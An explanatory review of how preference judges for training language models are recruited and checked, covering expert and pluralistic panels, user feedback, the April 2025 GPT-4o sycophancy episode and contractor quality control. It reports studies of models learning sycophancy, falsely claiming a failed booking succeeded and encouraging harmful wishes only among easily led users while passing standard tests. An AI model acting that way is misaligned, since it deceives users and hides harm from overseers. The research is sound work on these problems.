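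The researchers also trained a separate reward model on each group's judgments, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model each time. They then measured how often each reward model picked the better response on RM-Bench, which covers chat, mathematics, code and safety, and on JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

| Judges | Comparisons collected | RM-Bench, mathematics | RM-Bench, code | RM-Bench, overall | JudgeBench, overall |
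|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 79.8% | 63.1% | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Science and mathematics graduates | 4,918 | 79.9% | 68.5% | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Software engineers | 8,857 | 71.4% | 65.5% | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| Fluent speakers of other languages | 8,063 | 82.4% | 66.8% | 82.4% | 69.4% |

The reward model trained on the science graduates' judgments did about as well as the one trained on general judgments, with roughly a quarter as many comparisons, so each comparison may have been more useful. But it had no advantage on RM-Bench's mathematics questions, where expertise might be expected to help most. On JudgeBench's coding questions, the reward model trained on the engineers' judgments was right 54.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the one trained on general judgments. This is probably because Wang, Zeng and colleagues had asked the engineers to consider comments and coding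 style as well as correctness, while the benchmarks test only whether the code works.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of expertise. The groups judged different prompts, in different numbers, and the fluent speakers worked for a different contracting firm. That firm's judges gave more hedged verdicts, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the firms may train judges to give stronger or weaker verdicts. A cleaner test is to have specialists and ordinary crowdworkers judge the same pairs, as in the MultiPref dataset, and train a separate reward model on each group's verdicts.

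In one part of the study, the researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter assistant with reinforcement learning, using two of the reward models separately. The first had learned from the general, science and programming judgments together, and the second from the fluent speakers' judgments alone. The first scored lower on RM-Bench, 79.9% against 82.4%, but produced the better assistant. On Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult user questions, the assistant's score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the first reward model and to 69.8 with the second.

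The reason may be response length. When the worse of two responses was also the longer one, the first reward model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the second's fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. AI judges grade Arena Hard, and they may also favor long answers. Part of the large gain may therefore be a change of style, and the gain is weak evidence on whether feedback from specialists makes a model's answers more correct.

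### Judges from many countries

On questions such as how a chatbot should speak to a grieving person, or whether it should mention God, the main concern is whose views the judges represent, because a degree does not qualify anyone to answer them. In the study by Ali and colleagues, the judges' gender made only a small difference to the finished models, but those judges came from just two countries.

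Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected feedback from a broader group of people for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 they used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each participant first filled in a survey about their background and values, then held conversations with some of 21 language models. The researchers asked for two conversations on any subject, two about the person's values and two about something controversial where they lived. Participants scored each response with a slider, and the researchers gave them no definition of a good answer. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and links every score to a detailed profile of the person who gave it.

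Survey participants largely agreed that it was important for a model to be factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100 and little spread. Their scores for whether a model should reflect their own values averaged 54 and varied widely. Almost everyone would therefore support a developer's effort to make responses accurate, but a developer who wants responses to reflect the right values must first decide whose values those are.

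PRISM's sample is broad but not representative of the world. Over 40% of participants came from Britain and the United States, where the samples roughly matched census figures on age, gender and ethnicity. Everyone spoke English, and the sample as a whole leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) describes a problem that a better panel of judges cannot fix. YouGov surveyed 15,000 people for the study, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, each with four possible responses. The researchers had chosen three of the four to differ along a known division in values, such as traditional versus secular views or security versus self-expression. In every country, people's choices spread widely across both divisions.

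The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts in English. Almost all the responses were on the secular and self-expressive side, in a region that matched only 41% of the people's scores. This matters for choosing judges because judges can only pick from the responses they see. Some people who write "I'm struggling with a loss" would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model writes two secular replies, a religious judge and an atheist may pick the same one and so appear to agree in the data. When the researchers drew four responses from one model, the set contained no traditional response, or no security-minded one, in 60% to 80% of cases.

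Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to ask one model to write four responses together that represent diverse values. They took prompts from PRISM and tried to train models towards each of the four value positions. Models trained on ordinary responses, even PRISM's originals from 21 different models, beat their starting points about as often as chance would predict. Training on the deliberately varied responses raised the win rate to between 70% and 90%. The same AI judge supplied all the preferences and scored the results, so the test shows that varied responses let models learn a difference in values, but not what happens when real people do the choosing.

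The researchers used the varied responses to collect a dataset, Community Alignment, from 3,603 paid judges in the same five countries. It contains 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so the dataset can show disagreement that a single judgment per prompt could not. The paper's training experiments did not use these human judgments.

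*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on Community Alignment data, once for India and once for Brazil. Each finished model answered 900 dilemmas, and an AI judge scored its answers on nine cultural traits, such as respect for hierarchy. The researchers compared these scores with country profiles from GLOBE, an international study of middle managers. Training brought the model moderately closer to India's profile but no closer to Brazil's, although Brazil had more training data.

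The same researchers also took preferences from an international values survey instead of a panel of judges. They used the answers of 100 people from each of 20 countries, and AI models turned each person's answers into dilemmas with a preferred and a rejected response. Training on these pairs reduced the distance from the national profile by 16% to 28% in the five countries tested.

Evaluators in India and Brazil also judged which responses were more typical of values in their country. Indian evaluators chose the survey-trained model over the one trained on Community Alignment 62% of the time, while Brazilian evaluators did so 52% of the time, close to chance. The test suits survey data because it asks about national values, whereas the Community Alignment judges chose the response they liked best. The evaluators saw only the prompts on which the two models' scores differed most.

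With DPO, the models trained for different countries also kept only about 18% of the variation between the real national profiles. When Agarwal and colleagues trained on the preferred responses alone, the models kept 30%. A developer can therefore recruit a panel carefully and still lose most of what distinguishes it during training.

### Different questions, different judges

One objection to representative panels is that most people are poor judges of facts. A sample of the public will contain few pharmacists, so nearly everyone will be guessing whether a dose is correct. Larger panels do not reliably solve this. If each judge is right 60% of the time and they judge independently, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time. If a convincing falsehood misleads them, so that each is right only 40% of the time, the same majority is right about 25% of the time. Anthropic's workers often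 chose responses with dead links, which shows how easily the second case can arise.

Coyne replies that a pipeline can use different judges for different questions. People with relevant knowledge should judge whether the dose is correct. A representative sample should judge whether repeating a slur from a song is offensive, because the community's view is the fact in question. The developer may decide whether its model sounds excited or neutral, because it has a legitimate interest in how its product speaks. A panel with authority should decide whether a model takes a position on a political controversy. Coyne's example is who won the 2020 American presidential election. The question has a factual answer, but whether the model should give it is a separate decision, and Coyne thinks the public should have a say in it.

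Using separate judges partly answers the objection, since a random sample of people would not have to judge pharmacology. It also fits the PRISM survey, in which people largely agreed that accuracy matters but differed over values. But real responses mix questions of fact and value. A reply about contraception may contain a medical claim, a tone and a moral assumption, and a judge who dislikes the assumption may rate the medical claim lower. Separate judges therefore help only if the developer also asks about each part separately. That requires more judgments for each response and more training, which Coyne accepts.

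In practice, the developer decides which questions go to experts and which go to the public panel. A company that classes a disputed matter as factual can send it to experts it chooses, and the panel never sees it. Representation can also conflict with a developer's other aims. Agarwal and colleagues generated training pairs that defend bribery, or greater rights to jobs for men than for women, wherever a survey respondent had held that view. Their trained models moved closer to the national profiles on most traits but hardly at all on equality between the sexes. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the model's existing safety training may be the cause.

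Coyne leaves open how much weight each group's judgments should get when they conflict, treating this as another question to assign to the developer, to people with relevant knowledge or to a representative panel.

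## What happens when ordinary users are the judges?

A chatbot's users write their own prompts, so they know whether a reply met their need, whereas OpenAI's contractors had to guess what the prompt writers wanted. Users also judge replies without pay. But people often ask about things they don't know, so they are better judges of tone and relevance than of accuracy.

Users' feedback reaches the developer in three forms. The simplest is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Because users don't compare two responses, these ratings don't produce the preference pairs that the Bradley–Terry loss and DPO need. Developers can instead use a method such as Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses marked good or bad. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which draws on thumbs ratings from users of Anthropic's Claude, notes two other limitations: the ratings apply to whole conversations,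 and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply.

ChatGPT also sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better. The resulting record looks like a contractor's comparison, but the developer has less control over its quality. As Cai and Li explain in *Users as Annotators* (2025), a developer can check contractors by asking questions whose answers it knows or by asking the same question twice, but it can't do this with users, who choose their own prompts and lose nothing by clicking at random.

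The third form is the user's next message. For example, a request to label the y-axis of a chart implies that the first chart had no label. For *WildFeedback* (2024), Shi, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 search 148,715 ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user was pleased or displeased. It found them in 12.8% of conversations, and displeasure was about two and a half times as common as pleasure. Automatic searches probably miss a lot. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. GPT-4o-mini found only about 36% of the feedback they had marked.

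Praise can mislead too. Liu, Zhang and Choi studied conversations from a public site where visitors test chatbots against each other, and found that the prompts that led to praise were of lower quality than randomly chosen ones. Many were "jailbreaks", attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and the users were praising it for complying. A pipeline that rewarded every praised response would also reward the model for breaking those rules.

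### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of user feedback going wrong is the April GPT-4o update, after which the model praised a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it happened. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each response with several weighted reward signals, which cover matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

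Suppose, for example, that a candid reply scores 2 on the main signal and 0 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 1 and 3. With no weight on the thumbs signal, the candid reply leads by a point. Once the thumbs signal has more than a third of the main signal's weight, the flattering reply leads, even though it still scores lower on the main signal.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give the new model to a small share of users and compare their behaviour with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the A/B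 results and decided to launch the model.

The A/B tests were very unlikely to catch the problem because they measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which reflect much the same user reactions as the new reward signal. If users reward flattery, a flattering model does well in both training and the A/B tests.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and began a rollback to the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

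OpenAI then promised to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help when users tire of flattery, but they can also stay satisfied with a model that never disagrees.

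The case does not isolate the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and published neither the weights nor any measurements of sycophancy.

### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF. They used GPT-4 to describe how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model predicted the crowdworkers' choices from those features with 71.3% accuracy, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. More truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen. No feature changed a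 response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

The researchers also collected 266 common misconceptions and compared persuasive responses that endorsed them with responses that corrected them. The reward model for Claude 2 scored the endorsement higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored explained corrections higher than endorsements, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also mostly chose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers did not hold the false beliefs, so the test may understate how often users who do hold them would prefer to be told they are right.

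*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Participants rated sycophantic responses higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Developers who train on such ratings, or who measure success by how many users return, would therefore reward sycophancy.

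A 2026 study found a weaker and less uniform preference. Agreement is often the right response, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an AI model grade both how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. For three datasets, they then calculated how often the preferred response was the more agreeable of the pair, minus how often it was the less agreeable:

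| Dataset | Judges | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Paid judges in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The figures are in percentage points. In HH-RLHF, much of the preference for agreement appears where the user was right. Only the Chatbot Arena voters, who were ordinary users, strongly favored agreement with invalid moral claims. The three datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the responses, so the table cannot show that having real users as judges caused the difference. The researchers did not train any models on the data.

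### When training makes a model more agreeable

A small preference among judges can still have a large effect on a model, or none. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it does. Let $p$ be the probability that the reference model agrees with a user's false claim, and let $\beta$ be the penalty strength from the RLHF objective. When the penalty is strong enough to keep the model near its starting point, training changes that probability by approximately

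$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

where the two $\bar r$ terms are the average reward for responses that agree with the claim and for responses that correct it. If the reference model agrees 20% of the time, agreement earns 0.5 more reward on average and $\beta$ is 1, agreement rises by about 8 percentage points. If the model almost never agrees, $p(1-p)$ is near zero and there is little to amplify. If corrections earn more, training makes the model less sycophantic.

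Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to test whether this gap was positive or negative. For each prompt containing a mistaken belief, they generated 64 responses that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, the endorsing responses scored higher on average. Best-of-N sampling then made responses more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others. This helps explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results with Claude 2's reward model. Responses that repeated a user's mistake became rarer under best-of-N sampling but more common during reinforcement learning, which started from a different model and used different prompts.

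Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answer, because a judge who holds a misconception will prefer an answer that confirms it. They did not test this. The Chatbot Arena figure fits the conjecture, but HH-RLHF fits it less well, since its workers also judged replies to their own messages. Those workers were paid to have these conversations, though, and may not have believed everything they typed.

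### Training on users who can be manipulated

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a more extreme case. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. They ran KTO on the newest conversations in each round, and the model became harmful within a few rounds. In one setting, the model had to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the error. Users rated the model poorly when it admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of travelling.

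In a therapy setting, the researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning that these users gave good ratings to replies that encouraged harmful wishes such as drug use. The users' background descriptions contained hints about who was easily led. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving the rest sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change. An A/B test that averages over all users would probably miss such behaviour too.

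Safeguards helped only in some cases. Williams and colleagues mixed safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this had little effect on the harmful behaviour. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. After this filtering, the model in the booking setting stopped lying about the booking but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

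The researchers chose the simulated users' weaknesses, so the experiment cannot show how many real people rate this way, but it does show that a small amount of such feedback can change a model's behavior. Hired judges are safer in one respect, because a model usually has no information about its judge and cannot adapt to that person's weaknesses. A chatbot with memory has such information about its user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user before a question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 percentage points on average.

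### Safer ways to use the data

One approach is to work out which users judge carefully. Cai and Li have two different models answer each prompt. If careful users prefer the stronger model's response a share $\mu$ of the time, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ (0 for random clicking, 1 for full care) picks it with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If a careful user picks the stronger model's response with probability $\mu = 0.74$, they would pick it about 37 times in 50, while a random clicker would pick it about 25 times. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness from these choices, and the developer drops the least attentive users. Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 choices each and trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO. Dropping the bottom 20% of users raised the trained model's win rate over its starting point by 1 to 6 percentage points,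 for example from 63% to 67%. When both responses came from the same model, $\mu$ was 0.5 and filtering did not help.

These careless users chose at random, and random errors do the least harm to training. The filter cannot detect a user who reads closely and prefers flattery. Such a user will look especially attentive if the stronger model is also more flattering. The experiments also assume that all careful users prefer the stronger model equally often, so people with unusual tastes may look careless.

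Bias towards agreement needs a different remedy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking whether a dataset rewards agreement with claims that need correcting, and rebalancing it before training. Shapira and colleagues instead propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response endorses a false belief in the prompt. They prove that the smallest penalty that prevents RLHF from making the model agree more than it did before changes the result of training as little as possible. This method requires a reliable way to detect false beliefs and agreement during training, and they have not yet trained a model with it.

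Developers can also train on what users write instead of how they vote. Shi and colleagues treated a response that drew a complaint as the rejected one. GPT-4, instructed to keep its answer safe, summarised what the user wanted and wrote a better response to serve as the preferred one. Training on these pairs raised the small model Phi 3's score on Arena Hard from 15.4% to 32.4%. Pairs that GPT-4 wrote and judged without any user feedback raised it to 30.5%, so users' complaints accounted for little of the gain. Liu, Zhang and Choi tried a similar method and found that it helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

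Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the usual tests undervalue user feedback. They planted four kinds of error, one at a time, in 500 good responses and asked two models to improve the resulting 2,000 flawed responses, with and without a simulated user's complaint. The larger model fixed 95.6% of the errors with the complaint and 86.3% without it, while the smaller model fixed 77.9% with it and 42.7% without. When only the revision made with the complaint fixed the error, the researchers asked a strong AI judge to choose between the two revisions. The judge chose the corrected one 80.9% of the time for the smaller model but only 54.6% for the larger.

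On real conversations the judge did worse, choosing the revision that addressed the complaint in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. These figures are less certain because the automatic check of whether a revision solved the user's problem agreed poorly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for the planted errors). An AI filter also classified only 48% of the real complaints as ones that would apply to everyone who asked the same question. A user who wants a pasta recipe to be vegan has a fair complaint, but training on it would lead the model to give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them.

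## What do training, practice and quality checks change?

Developers have little control over the users who click ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but they can train the judges they hire, correct their mistakes and drop careless ones. Two OpenAI projects, published a year apart, give some idea of what this changes. Both used roughly 60,000 human comparisons to train models to summarise Reddit posts, and several researchers worked on both. The researchers supervised their judges much more closely in the second project.

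### Judges who rewarded copying

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. For each comparison, a judge supplied by Scale AI, a data-labelling company, read a text and chose the best of four summaries. The judges learned the task from written instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had answered themselves. They worked while the model trained, so they saw its latest summaries, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during training.

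On four-option questions, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They agreed with the judges on only 46% of the questions about Reddit summaries.

The finished models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. A majority of three judges preferred the model's summary to one written by a person on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But simply taking the first three sentences of the text beat the trained model on 55% of the posts and 60% of the articles.

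One advantage of copying is that copied sentences are usually true to their source. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model and found 26 accurate from the copying model, compared with 8 from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. The instructions told judges to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but did not mention copying. Neither the accuracy of copied text nor the instructions explain why judges preferred it to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some judges mainly checked whether a summary was copied, which is quick to do. They missed this habit during training and blamed the continuous collection of answers, since the reward model might already have learned from a poor judge's work by the time anyone identified that judge.

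The same judges evaluated the finished models, so their habit also raised the final scores. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous" and published samples so readers could judge for themselves.

### A second attempt with closer supervision

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, changed how they collected judgments in two ways. They sent out comparisons in large batches and retrained their models between batches, which left time to check the answers. They also kept in close contact with the judges, giving them detailed instructions, answering questions in a shared chat room, telling them regularly how well they were doing and tracking how often the judges agreed with the researchers.

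| | 2019 project | 2020 project |
|---|---|---|
| Source of judges | Scale AI | Upwork (a freelancing site), Scale AI and Lionbridge |
| Question | Best of four summaries | Better of two summaries |
| Timing | Continuous, during training | Large batches |
| Model size | 774 million parameters | 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters |
| Judges agree with researchers | 46% (kappa 0.28) | 77% (kappa 0.54) |
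| Researchers agree with each other | About 60% (kappa 0.47) | 73% (kappa 0.46) |

The kappas are calculated from the published percentages, assuming that guessing would be right 25% of the time with four options and 50% with two. They are only roughly comparable across the two kinds of question. Even so, the researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both projects, while the judges' agreement with them nearly doubled.

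The finished models also wrote better summaries. Judges preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries were preferred about 65% of the time, even after the researchers adjusted for their greater length.

The clearest sign that the judges' standards had changed is how they rated summaries that simply copied the first three sentences of a text. In 2019, judges preferred these to the human-written summaries of Reddit posts 97% of the time, but in 2020 copying did poorly on Reddit posts. For news articles, the 2020 judges still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked by hand. Some of what looked like laziness in 2019 may therefore have been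 fair judgments of weak human summaries. The 2020 researchers had also filtered their Reddit data for quality, so their human summaries may have been better than those used in 2019.

Several other changes prevent a clean comparison. The 2020 models were larger, and a separate network estimated their future reward, because updates to a shared network can damage what the language model already knows. Reinforcement learning also began from a model trained to imitate human summaries, whereas most of the 2019 runs began from the raw language model. Ziegler and colleagues had also tried the imitation start, and that version copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit posts, with the same judges. The starting point could therefore explain why the 2020 models copied less, but it cannot explain why judges stopped rewarding copying, since the 2019 judges preferred the copying model to the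 imitation-start version on 80% of Reddit posts.

A fair test would train the same model twice, once on answers from closely supervised judges and once on answers from judges who had only read the instructions. Neither project did this. Stiennon and colleagues also reported that supervision took thousands of hours of judges' work and a significant amount of their own time. They changed the instructions, the feedback and the monitoring together, so their results don't show which of these a developer with less time should keep.

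### How developers catch careless work

Quality checks begin before the work starts. OpenAI tested contractors for InstructGPT by comparing their answers with its researchers' answers. Mercor, a company that recruits contractors for AI developers, holds AI-led video interviews and asks a small percentage of applicants to share their screens, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Screening measures what people can do when they are trying to get a job, so it gives little information about how carefully they will work after hundreds of comparisons.

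Developers therefore mix questions with known answers, often called golden questions, into the ordinary work. Suppose a judge reads carefully on a share $\eta$ of questions and clicks at random on the rest. If careful judges would choose response $A$ with probability $p$, this judge chooses it with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If every careful judge would choose $A$ on a check question, someone clicking at random has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting ten such questions right. If only 60% of careful judges would choose $A$, the random clicker still chooses it 50% of the time, and a developer needs roughly 25 times as many questions to distinguish the clicker from a careful judge.

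Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, reach the same conclusion with a formal model. A good golden question has a nearly certain answer and looks like the ordinary questions around it. Survey researchers often use a more obvious trap, such as a sentence that tells the reader to pick a particular option, but a judge who spots it can concentrate for that one question and then go back to clicking carelessly. In experiments on Prolific, golden questions chosen from real preference data revealed judges' behaviour better than these traps did.

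Liu, Cai and colleagues used a reward model to help choose the golden questions. This is risky because a reward model can be confidently wrong, as the Anthropic model described earlier sometimes was about polished but misleading answers. If a pair of answers that the model misjudged became a golden question, the check would penalise the judges who got it right.

Another check is to ask several judges the same question. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their questions to five judges each to measure agreement. Developers can also compare judges' answers to some questions with an expert's. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Humans Help LLMs* that this works badly for preferences, because careful people may want different things. If the public splits 60 to 40 on a question, two careful people, such as a judge and the expert, agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A random clicker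 agrees with the expert 50% of the time, so the comparison barely separates careful judges from random clickers.

A simple way to check a judge's consistency is to show them the same pair of responses twice, some time apart. A careful judge with settled taste gives the same answer both times, while someone clicking at random does so half the time. Because the check compares judges with themselves rather than with each other, it doesn't penalize unusual opinions. But judges who always pick the longer response, or who remember their first answer, also pass.

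Time limits are cheaper but cruder. A minimum time per question catches people who answer without reading. A maximum keeps costs down but can encourage the kind of shortcut that Ziegler and colleagues suspected. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a newspaper report in which tighter time limits led a contractor who rates Google's AI to doubt the quality of her work. In 2023, a contractor for the data company Appen wrote to the US Congress that the pace of work would make Google's chatbot "faulty" and "dangerous".

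### Paying for careful answers

A developer can also tie judges' pay to these checks. Both 2025 papers use what economists call a principal–agent model, in which a company announces how it will pay a judge, the judge decides how much effort to make, and the company sees only the answers it checks. They measure a payment scheme by its shortfall, which is how much worse the company does than if it could observe effort directly.

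One scheme pays a base wage plus a fixed bonus to anyone who passes the check. Another, called a linear contract, raises pay in proportion to the judge's average score on the checked answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that the shortfalls shrink as

$$\text{fixed bonus: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{I\,n\log n}} \qquad\qquad \text{linear pay: } \frac{1}{I\,n}$$

up to a constant, where $n$ is the number of checked answers and $I$ measures how much each one reveals about effort. Raising $n$ from 100 to 400 cuts the shortfall to a quarter under linear pay, but only to about 44% under the fixed bonus. No other contract shrinks the shortfall at a faster rate than linear pay. Earlier theory had favoured the fixed bonus, because it assumed that workers choose among a few fixed levels of effort. Real judges can ease off gradually, to the point where they will probably still pass.

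These results assume that judges weigh only pay against effort and that careless answers are random. The theory doesn't cover judges who misunderstand the instructions or want to harm the model. Bonuses for matching a known answer also reward judges for guessing what the developer thinks. That suits what Coyne calls the extension role, in which judges stand in for the developer. But when judges are supposed to report a community's views, these bonuses reward them for hiding their disagreement, so bonuses based on self-consistency would be safer.

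### What high agreement can hide

Many of these checks reward agreement, but the 2019 project shows that judges can consistently favor something the researchers did not want. A majority of judges preferred the copying model to human writers on 96% of posts, and only a comparison with the researchers' own answers exposed the mismatch.

Agreement also rises when judges stop working independently. Suppose careful judges agree 73% of the time, and half of all judges secretly paste their questions into the same chatbot, which always gives the same answer to the same question. In a quarter of pairs, both judges use the chatbot and always agree. If the other pairs still agree 73% of the time, the overall rate rises to about 80%, and a manager who looked only at that number would conclude that quality had improved.

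Narrow instructions have a similar effect. A rule that marks down any reply with an emoji will produce almost perfect agreement because emojis are easy to spot, but that agreement rate doesn't measure whether the reply was correct. Stiennon and colleagues found that their judges agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (77% against 73%), though the difference is within the margin of error. If the difference is real, training had made the judges apply the standard more uniformly than the researchers who set it.

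Removing outliers can do the most damage, because it removes minority views as well as careless work. Suppose three people judge each question, 30% of the public holds a minority view, and the developer drops judges who are often outvoted two to one. A judge with the minority view is outvoted 49% of the time (0.7²), and a judge with the majority view 9% of the time (0.3²). HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer2-Preference both filtered their judgments by agreement.

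Stiennon and colleagues saw this limit in their own method. They wrote that deciding what makes a good summary is fairly simple, but that researchers' answers should probably not be the gold standard where people disagree about how a model should behave. They recommended hiring judges from the groups the technology affects.

### Rating ChatGPT's replies in 2026

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology news site 404 Media in September 2026, describes how OpenAI now uses human judges. It draws on leaked instruction guides, internal chat channels and a person who works with the data. Hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, without usernames, and judge replies to them. They read the user's prompt, sometimes with a summary of the user's past chats, and write down what the user seems to want. According to the French technology site Clubic, each contractor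 then compares four replies and notes at least three points that match or depart from the behaviour OpenAI wants. They score each reply from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and justify the choice in writing.

The guides are meant to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and to stop it from claiming personal experience. It is allowed to write "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to...". Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* reports that these contractors do not grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. Even perfect agreement among them would therefore be weak evidence that the replies are true.

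One contractor said the work pays more than $50 an hour, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. Mercor's *Generalist* listing offers $25 to $35 for similar ranking work. The same contractor said the job is repetitive and the guidelines change often and have sometimes contradicted one another. If a new guideline only makes judges stricter, the order of the four replies to a prompt should stay the same, but if it changes which reply should win, older scores contradict newer ones and add noise to the training data of a reward model that uses both.

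Judges who use AI are a harder problem. Cox's second report, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), quotes a contractor who said that people use AI "all the time" and that it is the fastest way to lose the job. Mercor told 404 Media that it removes anyone it catches. One former contractor admitted using AI, saying "I just needed a little boost". Internal documents put the workforce on OpenAI's various projects at more than 10,000, and these accounts come from a handful of anonymous contractors, so they don't show how common the practice is.

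Checks designed to catch random clicking do little to catch workers who use chatbots, because a chatbot will usually answer correctly when the right answer is nearly certain and will often give the same answer twice. OpenAI's projects instead rely on contractors who review other contractors' written work. An internal document bars these reviewers from using AI-detection software, which it calls unreliable, and tells them to judge the overall pattern. They look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Written reasons therefore help catch cheating as well as explain a score.

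The reviewers must not tell a contractor why they suspect AI use, because that would make it easier to hide. Stiennon and colleagues, by contrast, relied on giving judges regular feedback on their work. A developer can explain why a score was wrong without revealing the signs of cheating, but judges who lose their jobs without explanation may find it harder to learn what good work looks like.

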